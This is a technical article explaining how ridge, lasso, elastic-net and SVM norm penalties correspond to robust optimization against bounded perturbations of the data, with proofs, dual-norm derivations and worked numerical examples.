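# Regularizers as robust optimization: which perturbations each training penalty defends against

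## Regularizers, perturbations and worst-case training

A regularizer is anything added to training that steers it away from simply fitting the data. Most are penalties, extra terms that make the training objective worse when, say, the model's weights are large or its output changes sharply with its input. Practitioners use them to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and tends to do badly on new ones. Definitions vary, and *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017), a taxonomy of the methods, defines regularization as "any supplementary technique that aims at making the model generalize better".

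Robust optimization is the search for solutions that still perform well under the worst change to the data within stated limits. For several common penalties, training with the penalty is the same problem as training without it against an adversary who may alter the data within a definite set. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, credit the first such result to a 1997 work on least squares by El Ghaoui and Lebret. Each such result matches a penalty to a set of changes that it guards against, though some of the matches are much looser than others.

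### The training loss and the opponent

A model with parameters θ turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x). A loss function ℓ measures how far that prediction lies from the right answer y, and the training loss is the average over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Ordinary training minimizes L(θ) over θ. Penalized training minimizes L(θ) + λh(θ), where h is the penalty and the number λ sets its strength.

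Robust optimization drops the penalty and brings in the opponent:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in U of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

In this min-max objective, for a fixed model, the opponent picks the change δᵢ to each example that raises the loss most, from a permitted set U. The trainer then chooses the θ with the lowest worst-case loss. U is called the uncertainty set. It needs limits because, as Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, no solution can do well if the opponent may change the data arbitrarily. The usual choice is a ball of radius ε, which contains every change of size at most ε.

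For neural networks, the inner maximum is generally intractable, so adversarial training approximates it. It alters each training input to raise the loss as much as it can within the allowed radius, updates the weights on the altered inputs, and repeats. Shaham and colleagues take one step on the input to raise the loss and one on the weights to lower it. Training is less effective when the search for harmful changes is weak. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that one failed attack is no evidence of robustness, since the search may have missed a more harmful change.

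A threat model specifies what the opponent may change, how to measure the change, and how large it may be. Security researchers usually want more detail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge of the system. The min-max objective implicitly assumes an opponent who wants the loss as high as possible and knows the finished model completely. A typical threat model for images, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses as an example, allows a change of at most 4/255 to each input value, which sets both the radius and how the change is measured.

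### Norms and dual norms

A norm assigns a size to a list of numbers. Three of them do nearly all the work in this subject:

- The l1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values.
- The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary length: the square root of the sum of squares.
- The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value.

The change (0.06, 0.08) therefore has size 0.14 in l1, 0.1 in l2 and 0.08 in l-infinity. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tie the choice of norm to what an attacker wants to keep small. A spammer wants to alter as few words as possible, which suits l1. Someone tampering with an image may prefer small changes to many or all of the pixels, which suits l2. An l-infinity limit lets every pixel change by the full radius at once.

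Suppose a model computes the linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two inputs, so its weights are w = (3, 4). Changing the inputs by δ changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. How far can an opponent move the score if δ must stay within radius 0.1?

| Norm limiting the change | Worst change | Score moves by | Norm of the weights that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 | l2: √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| l-infinity | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | l1: 3 + 4 = 7 |
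| l1 | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 | l-infinity: 4 |

Under l2 the opponent does best by pushing in the direction of the weights themselves. Under l-infinity each coordinate has its own allowance, so the opponent uses all of them. Under l1 the coordinates share one allowance, and it pays to spend the whole of it on the coordinate with the largest weight. (Something similar happens in neural networks: Shaham and colleagues found handwritten digits that a network misread after an l1 attack on a single pixel.)

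In every row the movement is the radius times a norm of the weights, and that norm is the dual of the one that limits the change. The definition is

‖w‖∗ = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

where w·δ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Scaling the allowed size from 1 to ε scales the maximum to ε‖w‖∗. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. It is easy to get this backwards. The l1 norm of the weights measures exposure to l-infinity changes, so a penalty on it makes sense against an opponent who nudges everything slightly, and much less sense against one who rewrites a single feature.

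Lecture notes from MIT use the same formula to explain that tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because the l1 norm of the weights is usually large when there are many inputs. Suppose a linear score reads 784 pixels, a 28-by-28 image, and every weight is 0.05 in absolute value. A radius means little unless its norm is also given, since at radius 0.1 an l-infinity perturbation can move the score by 3.92, an l2 perturbation by 0.14, and an l1 perturbation by 0.005.

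The choice of norm matters in tests on trained networks too. *Auto-ART* (2026) re-examined ten models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, with attacks under several norms. Compared with the l-infinity test alone, measured robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged across the norms and 23.5 points lower when only the most damaging norm counted. For models trained against l-infinity changes, l1 attacks were consistently the most damaging. None of these norms captures which images look similar to a person. Zhao defends the norm ball on the more modest grounds that it makes the opponent's power explicit and reproducible.

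### Exact equivalence, approximation and resemblance

So far the opponent has moved only a score. To get from there to a penalty, suppose the right answer for the input (1, 1) is 10. The score is 7, so the absolute error is 3. An l-infinity opponent with radius 0.1 lowers both inputs to 0.9, the score drops to 6.3, and the error becomes 3.7. The increase is 0.7 again, and it would be 0.7 for any other input and any other right answer, because the opponent can always push the score away from the target. For every choice of weights, then,

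worst-case absolute error = absolute error + ε‖w‖₁

and averaging over the training examples leaves the last term as it is. This is an exact equivalence: the penalized loss equals the worst-case loss for every value of the parameters. The penalty weight λ is the radius, and anyone can read the threat model straight off the objective.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) use this strict sense in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*. Others use looser definitions, such as the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), which calls two penalized problems equivalent if every penalty weight in one has a corresponding weight in the other that gives the same set of best solutions. This is still a strong statement, since the two problems can produce the same trained models. But the corresponding weight may be different and depend on the data, in which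 case we can no longer read the radius from λ.

A weaker kind of claim is a first-order approximation, which holds only as the radius shrinks towards zero. For a differentiable loss, Zhao estimates the rise in loss under attack as about ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient (the rates at which the loss changes as each input changes). With squared error, the attack in the case above raises the loss from 3² = 9 to 3.7² = 13.69, a rise of 4.69. The estimate is 0.1 × 42 = 4.2, about a tenth too low. With a radius of 0.01, the estimate is 0.42 and the true rise is 0.4249, an error of about one percent. So a penalty on the gradient approximates the effect of very small attacks well but becomes less accurate as attacks grow, and the formula doesn't show at what radius it stops being useful.

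Bounds on the worst-case loss also belong at this middle strength. Bertsimas and Copenhaver study linear regression on m examples, where the opponent may change every entry of the data table by up to λ and the loss is the square root of the summed squared errors. The worst-case loss is between the ordinary loss plus λ‖w‖₁ and the ordinary loss plus √m·λ‖w‖₁. With 10,000 examples, the two penalties differ by a factor of 100. A low upper bound still guarantees a low worst-case loss, but minimizing the bound may not find the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that when the robust and penalized problems aren't equivalent, they may have no solution in common, whatever the penalty weight.

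The weakest claim is that two methods behave alike, with no equation or inequality connecting them. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) describes adversarial training of a linear model as similar to ridge regression under l2 changes and to the lasso under l-infinity changes. Ridge regression penalizes the squared l2 norm of the weights, and the lasso penalizes their l1 norm. With a default radius, the l-infinity version performed nearly as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out parts of the data), so it can give good predictions without the tuning. But similar accuracy alone does not establish a radius within which the lasso model is safe.

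### Worst-case and average-case changes

Many regularizers involve random changes, which are much milder than chosen ones when there are many inputs. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), if a separate coin flip decides whether each input moves up or down by 0.1, the score moves by 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 or −0.7, each with probability one quarter. The average movement is zero and the typical size (the root mean square) is 0.5, which is close to the worst case of 0.7. In the 784-pixel example, coin flips typically move the score by 0.14, while the opponent can move it by 3.92, which is 28 times as much. When the weights are of equal size, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image.

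A model can withstand random noise of a given size and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size. Training against average-case perturbations, which are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, is a different problem from min-max training, even when every possible draw lies inside the uncertainty set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and adversarial training as robust but conservative. It proposes a compromise in which the model must withstand most changes in the set but may fail on a small proportion.

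People overlook a second average in the min-max objective, which takes the worst change for each example and then averages over the examples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* makes this point about test scores, where "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

### Changes before training and changes after it

NIST distinguishes poisoning, which attacks the training stage, from attacks on the deployed model, such as evasion, where the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. The min-max objective models evasion, even though each δᵢ is attached to a training example, because the opponent acts after the trainer has fixed θ. The altered training examples stand in for inputs that the finished model will receive later.

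*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the two fields by whether the statistician acts before or after the data are perturbed. In distributionally robust optimization, the statistician chooses a model first, and the opponent then chooses a whole data distribution near the observed one. This approach is pessimistic because it prepares for a future shift. In classical robust statistics, the contamination has already happened, so the statistician can try to undo it. This allows a more optimistic approach, a min-min problem that searches for the model and the plausible cleaned-up data that fit each other best. Robust statistics therefore discounts an outlier as a probable error, whereas distributionally robust optimization prepares for more like it.

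Both kinds of change can occur in one project, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) models them as a sequence in which the training data is contaminated and the test distribution then shifts. A defense against one does not necessarily protect against the other. Zhao gives the example of adversarial training that hardens a classifier against small changes to its inputs but does not detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted through the training data.

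### Threat models that nobody chose

In principle, one could choose the perturbations first and then derive the penalty that defends against them. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) do this for linear classifiers in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, asking which type of regularization suits a given set of perturbations. Even specialists pay little attention to how the perturbations are chosen. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) observes that different uncertainty sets can lead to very different solutions, and that there is little insight into how to select between families of them.

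In practice, people usually start with a familiar penalty rather than a set of perturbations, and tune the penalty's weight until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data and contain no attacks. But where a penalty is exactly equivalent to robust optimization, the penalty and its weight determine the norm and radius of the perturbations the model is trained to withstand. People therefore set this norm and radius without considering whether the likely attacker changes a few features or all of them.

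The strength of weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, is largely set by convention and validation loss. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that 0.1 has become "a kind of default" in language-model pretraining. In their own runs, the value with the lowest validation loss was between 0.5 and 1.0 for four models trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than both of the larger values they tried. Whether weight decay in a deep network corresponds to any uncertainty set is a hard question. If it does, the best radius in these experiments changed with the length of training and did not depend on an attacker.

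## Ridge and lasso penalties in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. Its two standard penalties, ridge and lasso, are the best-understood examples of penalties that protect against particular perturbations of the data. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, considered least-squares problems whose data are unknown but lie within known bounds, and minimized the largest error that any such data could produce. Their method amounts to Tikhonov regularization, which statisticians call ridge regression. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, independently solved a very similar problem. They were dissatisfied with total least squares, an older method that allows for errors in the inputs by correcting the data until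 the model fits. That method sets no limit on the corrections in advance, so it can greatly change measurements that were almost exact.

A decade later, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) showed in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that the lasso also solves a robust optimization problem, but with different limits on the perturbations. Bertsimas and Copenhaver then worked out when regularized and robust regression are equivalent, and one of their theorems yields both earlier results.

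### The proof

The training inputs form a matrix X, with a row for each of the m examples and a column for each feature, and the targets form a vector y. A model with coefficients w has residuals z = y − Xw. The loss is ‖z‖₂, the square root of the sum of squared residuals.

The opponent adds a matrix of changes Δ to X, which changes the residuals from z to z − Δw. Every set in this section that contains Δ also contains −Δ, so we can use the simpler form z + Δw instead.

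Let g be the norm that measures the residuals and h a norm that measures the coefficients. Allow the opponent every Δ that satisfies g(Δw) ≤ λh(w) for all possible w. The theorem states that, for any residuals and any coefficients,

max over Δ of g(z + Δw) = g(z) + λh(w)

Half of this is the triangle inequality, by which the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

g(z + Δw) ≤ g(z) + g(Δw) ≤ g(z) + λh(w)

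So the opponent can never increase the loss by more than the penalty. It remains to find a change that increases it by exactly that much. For this, Δw must point in the same direction as z, so that their sizes add, and must have size λh(w).

Choose a list of numbers v whose size in the dual norm of h is 1 and for which v·w = h(w). Such a list always exists. Then let the entry of Δ in row i and column j be

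λ zᵢvⱼ / g(z)

Every row of this table is a multiple of the same vector v, so the table is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying it by w gives λh(w) · z/g(z), which has size λh(w) and points in the same direction as the residuals z. Adding it to z therefore increases the size of z from g(z) to g(z) + λh(w) without changing its direction.

The change is also in the set. For any other coefficients u, its effect has size λ|v·u|, which is at most λh(u) because v has dual size 1. If the residuals are all zero, the same argument works with any direction of size 1 in place of z/g(z).

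The equality holds for every w, so minimizing the left side is the same problem as minimizing the right side. Bertsimas and Copenhaver apply the same argument to matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries of a table, and obtain the nuclear norm penalty (the sum of a matrix's singular values).

### Which changes each penalty matches

For ridge, measure both residuals and coefficients in l2. The theorem then allows every Δ that satisfies ‖Δw‖₂ ≤ λ‖w‖₂ for all w. A more familiar set limits the Frobenius norm of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. This set is smaller, but it contains the rank-one change from the proof, so the worst case is the same:

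max of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ over Frobenius norm ≤ λ equals ‖y − Xw‖₂ + λ‖w‖₂

The lasso case keeps the l2 norm for the residuals but measures the coefficients in l1, so the condition becomes ‖Δw‖₂ ≤ λ‖w‖₁ for all w. Setting one coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0 picks out one column of Δ, so every column must have l2 norm at most λ. By the triangle inequality, this is also sufficient. An l1 penalty therefore corresponds to a separate limit on the perturbation of each feature's column, with no additional limit on the columns together.

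Take two examples with residuals 3 and 4, coefficients (0.6, 0.8) and a radius of 0.5. Before any change the loss is 5.

| Limit on the changes | Worst change to example 1 | Worst change to example 2 | New residuals | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table: Frobenius norm ≤ 0.5 | (0.18, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.32) | 3.3, 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Each column: l2 norm ≤ 0.5 | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4) | 3.42, 4.56 | 5.7 |
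| Each entry: at most 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.7, 4.7 | 5.98 |

The ridge penalty adds 0.5 × 1 and the lasso penalty adds 0.5 × 1.4. The first two losses therefore exactly equal the penalized losses, but the equivalence fails for the third.

The first two rows differ in how the opponent distributes the changes across columns. Under the Frobenius limit, the two columns of changes have sizes 0.3 and 0.4, in proportion to the coefficients. Under the column limits, each has the full 0.5. Xu and colleagues give a general rule that covers both cases. If the vector of column sizes of Δ is limited in some norm that ignores signs and order, the penalty is the dual norm of the coefficients. An l2 limit on this vector gives ridge, and an l-infinity limit gives the lasso.

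This lets a modeller derive the penalty from the perturbations they want to defend against. For example, if the opponent can corrupt at most k features, each by up to λ, the worst choice is the k features with the largest absolute coefficients, and the penalty is λ times the sum of those absolute values. With k = 1, the loss in the earlier example would be 5.4.

The same penalty can correspond to more than one uncertainty set. Suppose the opponent adds 0.5 to the first feature of example 1 and 0.5 to the second feature of example 2, and leaves the other two entries alone. The Frobenius norm of this change is 0.71, well above the limit, yet the residuals become 3.3 and 4.4 and the loss is again 5.5. The set in the theorem is the largest one that a penalty covers. Setting z = 0 shows this, because any Δ that never raises the loss by more than λh(w) must then satisfy g(Δw) ≤ λh(w), which is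 the theorem's condition. Ridge therefore also protects against some changes outside the Frobenius ball.

If the opponent may also move the targets y by some total l2 amount, the worst-case loss rises by that amount whatever the coefficients are, so the solution doesn't depend on it, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out. Ordinary least squares is already the best response to such changes, and a penalty on the coefficients adds no protection against them. Changes to the inputs and targets interact only when they share one budget. The targets then behave like one more column whose coefficient is always −1, and the ridge penalty becomes λ√(‖w‖₂² + 1).

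### What squaring changes

Everything so far concerns the unsquared loss, ‖y − Xw‖₂. Most software squares it, and for ridge it squares the penalty as well:

‖y − Xw‖₂² + α‖w‖₂²

Squaring the worst-case loss gives ‖z‖₂² + 2λ‖z‖₂‖w‖₂ + λ²‖w‖₂², which differs from the ridge objective because the middle term multiplies the norm of the residuals z by the norm of the coefficients w. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that an exact match with the squared loss is possible but requires more complicated uncertainty sets.

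The two versions still produce largely the same models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues set the gradient of the unsquared objective to zero and find that its solution is a ridge solution with weight

α = λ × (norm of the residuals) / (norm of the coefficients)

where both norms are those of the fitted model. This is only the looser kind of equivalence, since α depends on the data. If the model in the example were the fitted one, a radius of 0.5 would correspond to a ridge weight of 2.5. For a lasso that penalizes the squared loss with weight α‖w‖₁, the same calculation gives a radius of α divided by twice the residual norm.

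The radius can be calculated from a fitted ridge model, but choosing the ridge weight α does not fix it in advance. If noisier targets raise the residual norm from 5 to 50 while the coefficients stay the same, the radius falls from 0.5 to 0.05 with α fixed at 2.5. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead treat the radius as the input. The user specifies how large the errors could be, and their algorithm finds α from that bound and the data by solving a one-variable equation.

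At the extremes the correspondence breaks down. In the unsquared problem, every coefficient is exactly zero once the radius reaches ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₂, a finite number. Ordinary ridge approaches zero but never gets there, however large the weight. And if the features can fit the targets perfectly, a small enough radius in the unsquared problem leaves the least-squares solution untouched, whereas ordinary ridge shrinks it at any positive weight. (Statisticians call the unsquared lasso the square-root lasso, and it is also equivalent to a distributionally robust problem.)

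### Why the lasso drops features

The lasso is popular because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The usual explanation is geometric and concerns the corners of the l1 ball. In Xu and colleagues' alternative explanation, a feature gets no weight if the opponent can make it useless with an allowed change to its column.

If the targets are (3, 4) and the only feature has the column (1, −0.5), the part of the column that points along the targets has length 0.2. An opponent with a radius of at least 0.2 can subtract that part, (0.12, 0.16), which leaves (0.88, −0.66), a column perpendicular to the targets. A linear model can't use this column to predict the targets, so the robust choice is to ignore the feature. For several features, Xu and colleagues prove that the lasso drops every feature that a perturbation within the radius could make perpendicular to the targets and to all the features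 it keeps.

Column limits lead to sparsity because they let the opponent neutralize every weak feature at the same time. The ridge opponent has a single limit on the total perturbation and divides it among the features in proportion to their coefficients. A feature with a tiny coefficient is therefore barely perturbed, and the fit usually keeps a little of it. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey of the field, states that "sparsity is a consequence of robustness", though this is true of the column-wise set and not of robust regression in general.

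The explanation also gives a way to choose the radius from the measurement noise. When features come from a noisy processing step whose error has a known size, Xu and colleagues suggest setting each column's limit so that the actual noise rarely exceeds it. If only the noise's mean and covariance are known, they bound the probability of exceeding the limit over all distributions with that mean and covariance. Unequal limits cⱼ give a weighted lasso, with penalty Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

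People usually rescale the features and then use the same penalty weight for all of them. This amounts to assuming that every feature has the same error relative to its size, which is doubtful if one column records age and another self-reported income.

Robustness here concerns the loss of a fixed model when its inputs change, and it does not imply that the training procedure is stable. A procedure is stable, roughly, if leaving out one training example hardly changes the resulting model's errors. Xu and colleagues prove that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable. The lasso can therefore be robust to every change in its uncertainty set and still select different features when the sample changes slightly.

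### Where the equivalence fails

In the last row of the example, every entry of the table could move by 0.5. This is the usual l-infinity threat model of adversarial training, which gives each example its own allowance. The opponent can push each residual away from zero by 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, so the loss becomes the norm of (3.7, 4.7), about 5.98. The upper bound is 5 + √2 × 0.7, about 5.99.

The gap is tiny, but adjusting the penalty can't close it. The triangle inequality is exact only when the change in the residuals points in the same direction as the residuals, and (0.7, 0.7) does not point in the same direction as (3, 4). If the residuals were 5 and 0, with the same coefficients, the loss before the attack would still be 5, but the worst case would be about 5.74. A penalty that depends only on the coefficients would be the same for both sets of residuals, so it can't match both worst cases.

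Bertsimas and Copenhaver map out which combinations of loss and limit are exact. Their results use the l_p norm, the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers of absolute values, and write q* for the number that makes l_q* the dual of l_q. The factor δ(a, b) is m^(1/a − 1/b) if a ≤ b, and 1 otherwise. For a loss that measures the residuals in l_p, with at least two examples:

| Limit on the changes Δ | Penalty in the upper bound | Exact if and only if |
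|---|---|---|
| Size of Δw in the loss's own norm ≤ λh(w), for all w | λh(w) | always |
| l_q norm of all the entries ≤ λ | λδ(p, q)‖w‖_q* | p is 1, q or ∞ |
| l_q norm of the singular values ≤ λ | λδ(p, 2)‖w‖₂ | p is 1, 2 or ∞ |
| ‖Δw‖_r ≤ λ‖w‖_q, for all w | λδ(p, r)‖w‖_q | p is 1, r or ∞ |
| l_q norm of each row ≤ λ | λm^(1/p)‖w‖_q* | p is 1 or ∞ |

The last line covers an attacker who alters each input separately. A norm penalty matches this attacker exactly if the loss is the sum of absolute errors or the single largest error, but not if it is the root of the summed squares. Least squares is therefore probably the wrong choice for anyone who wants to infer a per-input radius from the penalty.

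When the match is inexact, the penalty is off by a factor that depends on the residuals. For entrywise changes and the l2 loss, the correct multiple of λ‖w‖₁ is largest, at √m, when all the residuals are equally large. It is close to its minimum of 1 when one residual is much larger than the others and the radius is small. For ordinary data, the multiple is nearer the maximum. With normally distributed residuals and a small radius, it is about 0.8√m, or 80 for m = 10,000 examples.

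The robust problem can have a solution that no penalty weight reproduces, as a small example shows. The first feature is 1 for three examples and 0 for three others, and the second feature is 0 for the first three and 1 for the others. The targets are 1, 1 and 4 in the first group and 2, 2 and 2 in the second, and the model has no intercept. Least squares sets each coefficient to the mean target of its group, which is 2 for both. The lasso shrinks both coefficients by the same amount, so they stay equal at every penalty weight.

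An opponent who can move every entry by 0.1 breaks this symmetry. The squared worst-case loss is

‖z‖₂² + 2λ‖w‖₁‖z‖₁ + mλ²‖w‖₁²

and the middle term contains the sum of the absolute residuals. It pulls the first coefficient away from the mean of 1, 1 and 4 and towards their median, which is 1. The second coefficient stays at 2, where the fit is perfect. The robust solution is about (1.68, 2), which no lasso weight can produce. The practical loss is small in this instance, since the best lasso model has a worst-case loss of 3.181 and the robust model has 3.135. The two families of solutions also meet eventually, because a large enough radius or penalty sets both coefficients to zero.

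The elastic net, which combines the two penalties, is exact again. In its unsquared form,

‖y − Xw‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ + μ‖w‖₂

is the worst-case loss against an opponent who adds two tables of changes, one with every column limited to λ and one with Frobenius norm limited to μ. Both worst changes push the residuals in the same direction, so their effects simply add. With both radii at 0.5, the loss in the running example is 5 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 6.2. Bertsimas and Copenhaver write the first limit entry by entry, but by their own bounds that set does not give an l1 penalty with weight λ. The limit has to apply to columns.

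### An opponent who sees the whole table

For either penalty, row i of the worst-case perturbation is proportional to the residual zᵢ of example i, so examples that the model fits well barely move and those with large errors move the most. With a ridge radius of 1 and 10,000 training examples, each input moves by only 0.01 in l2 norm if the residuals are all the same size. If one outlier accounts for nearly all of the error, its input moves by almost 1.

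To cause the worst-case loss, the opponent must know every residual and coordinate its changes across the entire training set. Someone who attacks a deployed model alters one input and has no reason to limit that change so that they can alter another input more. The radius in the ridge or lasso equivalence is therefore not the size of attack that the model can withstand on a single input. To cover an attacker who can move every entry by 0.1, a lasso fitted to 10,000 examples would need a column radius of 10, because a column of 10,000 changes of 0.1 has an l2 norm of 10.

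Errors in a whole column, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, are closer to what the lasso set describes, but even these have no particular reason to line up with the residuals. In the example, a change that shifts the residuals by 0.5 raises the loss from 5 to 5.5 if it lines up with them, but only to about 5.02 if it is at right angles to them. Ridge can also be read as the average effect of random noise in the inputs, which is often more realistic for faulty instruments than the worst-case reading.

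Both penalties give some protection against attacks on single inputs, because smaller coefficients limit how far such an attack can move a prediction. That limit depends on the fitted coefficients, though, so two models trained with the same λ on different data can have very different limits.

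## Norm penalties and optimizers in linear classification

A linear classifier predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x + b, so a small perturbation to an input far on the correct side of the boundary doesn't change its predicted label. This differs from regression, where an opponent can always do some harm because any push away from the target raises the error. In classification, the link between penalties and perturbations therefore depends on how many training points lie close enough to the boundary for a perturbation to do harm.

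### One budget for the whole training set

The support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, uses the hinge loss. Let sᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) be the score of training point i, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The hinge loss is

max(1 − sᵢ, 0)

so it is zero for scores of 1 or more and rises in a straight line below that. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an opponent with a single budget c for moving all n training points. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, then for every w and b

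max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b), 0) = Σᵢ max(1 − sᵢ, 0) + c‖w‖∗

By the definition of the dual norm, moving xᵢ by δᵢ lowers its score by at most ‖δᵢ‖‖w‖∗. The hinge loss never rises by more than the score falls, so the total loss over all points rises by at most c‖w‖∗. The opponent achieves this rise by using the whole budget c to move one misclassified point in the worst direction. That point's loss is already on the sloping part of the hinge, so each unit of lost score adds a unit of loss. When the classes are not separable, at least one point is misclassified whatever the weights, so the equivalence is exact.

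An opponent who can move only one point, by up to c, can cause the same worst-case loss as one who can spread a total movement of c over many points. The same penalty therefore defends against both kinds of corruption.

Practitioners often average the losses instead of summing them, and a penalty of λ‖w‖∗ then corresponds to a total budget of nλ, or λ per point on average. Standard SVMs also square the norm. If the penalty on the summed loss is (α/2)‖w‖₂², matching the gradients gives a budget of α‖w‖₂, where w is the fitted model, so the budget depends on the data, as it does in ridge regression.

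On separable data, some classifiers give every point a score above 1, and small perturbations then add no loss. The penalized loss is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This affects kernel SVMs, which apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, because the widely used Gaussian kernel always makes the classes separable. The perturbations in that case apply to the transformed inputs, but Xu and colleagues show how to relate them to changes in the original inputs. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), an input change of l2 size r moves the transformed point by at most r√(2γ), so protection in the transformed space carries over to the original inputs.

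The equivalence also suggests an unusual explanation for why SVMs work on new data. Xu and colleagues treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. With enough data, nearly every test point can be paired with a training point that has the same label and lies within a small distance c. The average test loss then exceeds the average training loss by at most c‖w‖₂ plus a remainder that shrinks to zero. They suggest choosing the penalty on the same principle, by splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a perturbed copy of the other, and measuring how far and in which directions the points moved.

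### A separate budget for each point

Adversarial training lets each training point move within its own radius. Under a shared budget c, which limits the total movement of all points, an attack can move any one point by c. To include every such attack, adversarial training must therefore give each point a radius of at least c, which allows a total movement of nc across n points. Xu and colleagues consider such sets overly conservative.

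With a radius of ε for each point, the opponent lowers every score by ε‖w‖∗, and the worst-case loss is

Σᵢ max(1 − sᵢ + ε‖w‖∗, 0)

The norm of the weights is now inside the loss. For example, suppose three training points have scores 2, 0.7 and −0.2, and the weights are (0.6, 0.8), whose l2 norm is 1.

| Attack or penalty | Loss at score 2 | Loss at score 0.7 | Loss at score −0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
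| None | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Shared l2 budget of 0.5, spent on the last point | 0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| l2 radius of 0.5 for each point | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Penalty of 1.5‖w‖₂ outside the loss | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The penalty in the last row covers a total movement of 3 × 0.5. It overstates the damage from the per-point attack by 0.5, because the score of 2 can drop by 0.5 without increasing that point's loss.

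More generally, if k points have attacked scores below 1, the worst-case loss rises with ‖w‖∗ at the rate kε. Adversarial training therefore acts like a norm penalty whose strength changes during training. As more attacked scores reach 1, k falls and the penalty weakens. A norm penalty added to the loss keeps the same strength however confident the model becomes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) draws this contrast between adversarial training and l1 weight decay. It uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), under which a point's contribution fades gradually instead of stopping at a threshold.

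The difference is smallest when the model fits badly. If nearly every point has an attacked score below 1, k is close to n, and adversarial training shrinks the weights about as much as a penalty of nε‖w‖∗ would.

### Maximum margin and maximal robustness

If the classes are separable and the radius is small enough, many classifiers have a worst-case hinge loss of zero. Multiplying w and b by a large enough number brings the loss to zero for any classifier that resists the attack, so minimizing this loss doesn't single one out. A more useful criterion is the largest radius a classifier withstands. For linear models, the classifier that maximizes this radius is the one with the smallest weights, in the dual norm, that gives every training point a score of at least 1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) revisits this result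 from a robust-optimization textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski.

To see why, fix a classifier and a radius ε. The worst change lowers the score of each point by ε‖w‖∗, so point i keeps its correct label as long as

ε < yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖∗

The smallest of these ratios over the training set is the classifier's margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Perturbations smaller than the margin cannot cause any training point to be misclassified. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the ratios nor the predictions, so we can rescale any separating classifier until its lowest score is 1. Its margin is then 1/‖w‖∗, so among classifiers scaled this way, the one with the smallest ‖w‖∗ has the largest margin.

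Suppose the training set has one positive example at (2, 1) and one negative example at (−2, −1). Three classifiers give both points a score of 1, and each minimizes a different norm.

| Weights | Norm they minimize | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | l1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | l2 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | l-infinity | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

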